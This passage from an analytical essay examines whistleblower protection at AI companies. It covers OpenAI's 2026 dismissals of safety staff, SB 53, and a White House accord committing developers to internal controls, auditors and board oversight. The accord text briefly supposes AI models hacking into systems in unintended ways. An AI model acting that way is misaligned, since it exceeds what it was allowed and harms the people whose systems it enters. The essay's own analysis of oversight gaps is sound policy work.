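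This record is a good reason to want more information from insiders. It is much weaker evidence about why OpenAI dismissed these three people, because it isn't clear that anything they allegedly shared concerned the undisclosed incidents. A company can also sincerely invite evaluators in while requiring staff to get approval for what they send. But the evaluator then sees only what the company has approved, which is close to what employees complained about in the Right to Warn letter.

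Bullock's position is compatible with much of this, because he was explaining which disclosures the law protects, while Turner, Scorah and Koch were asking whether anybody should rely on a company's account of its own conduct. Someone who agreed with both could conclude that staff need a well-protected route to the government, and that evaluators need a right to question staff without the company choosing the answers.

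### The safety executive dismissed in January

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation earlier in the year. In January 2026, the month SB 53 took effect, it dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns in the previous few weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed an "adult mode".

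OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. It gave the reason as sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. She and OpenAI disagree about whether the misconduct happened, whereas Korbak's dispute with the company seems to be mainly about what his job allowed.

Sayidali, Koch and their colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this sends a message to everyone still at the company. The timing is some evidence of retaliation, but weak, because a safety executive's job involves objecting to launches, and a dismissal for any reason would often come soon after an objection.

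Better evidence would include the date of the discrimination complaint, how OpenAI had treated other managers accused of the same thing, and what the people who decided to dismiss her wrote to each other about her. A complaint made before her objection would help OpenAI, while an investigation that began only afterwards would help her. OpenAI probably holds most of these records, and she might have to sue to see them. Colleagues who could support her may still depend on the company for their pay.

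Both explanations could also be partly true. A company might receive a genuine complaint about an executive and act on it more harshly because she had been getting in the way of a launch. SB 53's contributing-factor rule would then help her, since her report would not have to be the main reason for the dismissal.

However, that rule would help her only if SB 53 protected her report, which seems doubtful because harm to children from a chatbot doesn't fit easily within the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would help only if she had reported a suspected violation of law, and she might not be able to enforce OpenAI's broader policy in court. She could therefore lose even with good evidence that OpenAI dismissed her for objecting.

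An employer that acted properly can also struggle to prove it. To convince the public, OpenAI might have to publish the details of one employee's complaint against another, which could be unfair to both employees.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Brockman signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary pledge. "Super intelligence" here is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had also made the Seoul commitments.

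Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls will monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
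2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangements, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

None of the four gives individual employees a way to report concerns or prohibits retaliation, so the accord has the same gap as the Seoul commitments.

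It is still more useful to a worried employee than paragraph VI of the Seoul text. If a safety leader altered a tester's result, an outside auditor could repeat the test and find the discrepancy without the tester having to accuse anyone. The board committee would also hear directly from the auditor, not only from the managers who run the controls.

But auditors learn a lot from talking to staff, and the four commitments do not protect an employee who tells an auditor something her managers left out. After the October dismissals, a tester at OpenAI would have particular reason to worry about this, because a former colleague says he lost his job over how he communicated with an evaluator the company had brought in.

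The accord's omission is easier to defend than Seoul's in one respect, because SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to run an anonymous internal channel and the accord did not need to repeat this. But SB 53 does not cover disclosures to the outside auditors on whom the accord relies. The omission is also harder to explain as an oversight, because by September 2026 people had been publicly debating whistleblower protection at AI companies for more than two years.

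On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. Duball does not mention whether the staff used the hotline or another formal channel. If they only told their managers, the episode shows that managers can ignore good advice, but it doesn't show that the channel failed.

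The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for its measures to become law later, so there is still room to add provisions on employee reporting.

On 3 December the White House published deadlines that it had agreed with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, with SpaceX in place of xAI. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee to review compliance. None of the five items concerns employee reporting, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

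### The official inquiries

In the week of the October dismissals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also opened an investigation into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan describes Bonta's subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from OpenAI's models, so it is not evidence that California is enforcing SB 53's whistleblower chapter over the dismissals.

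Both inquiries could still make employee reports more useful. If a safety researcher knows of an incident that OpenAI unlawfully failed to report, SB 53 would protect them for disclosing it to officials who are already investigating the company.

Representative Greg Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. A full answer could show what the researchers shared and who received it. But a letter from one member of Congress cannot compel a company to reply, and Turner, Scorah and Koch say that OpenAI had already refused to answer members' questions about other incidents.
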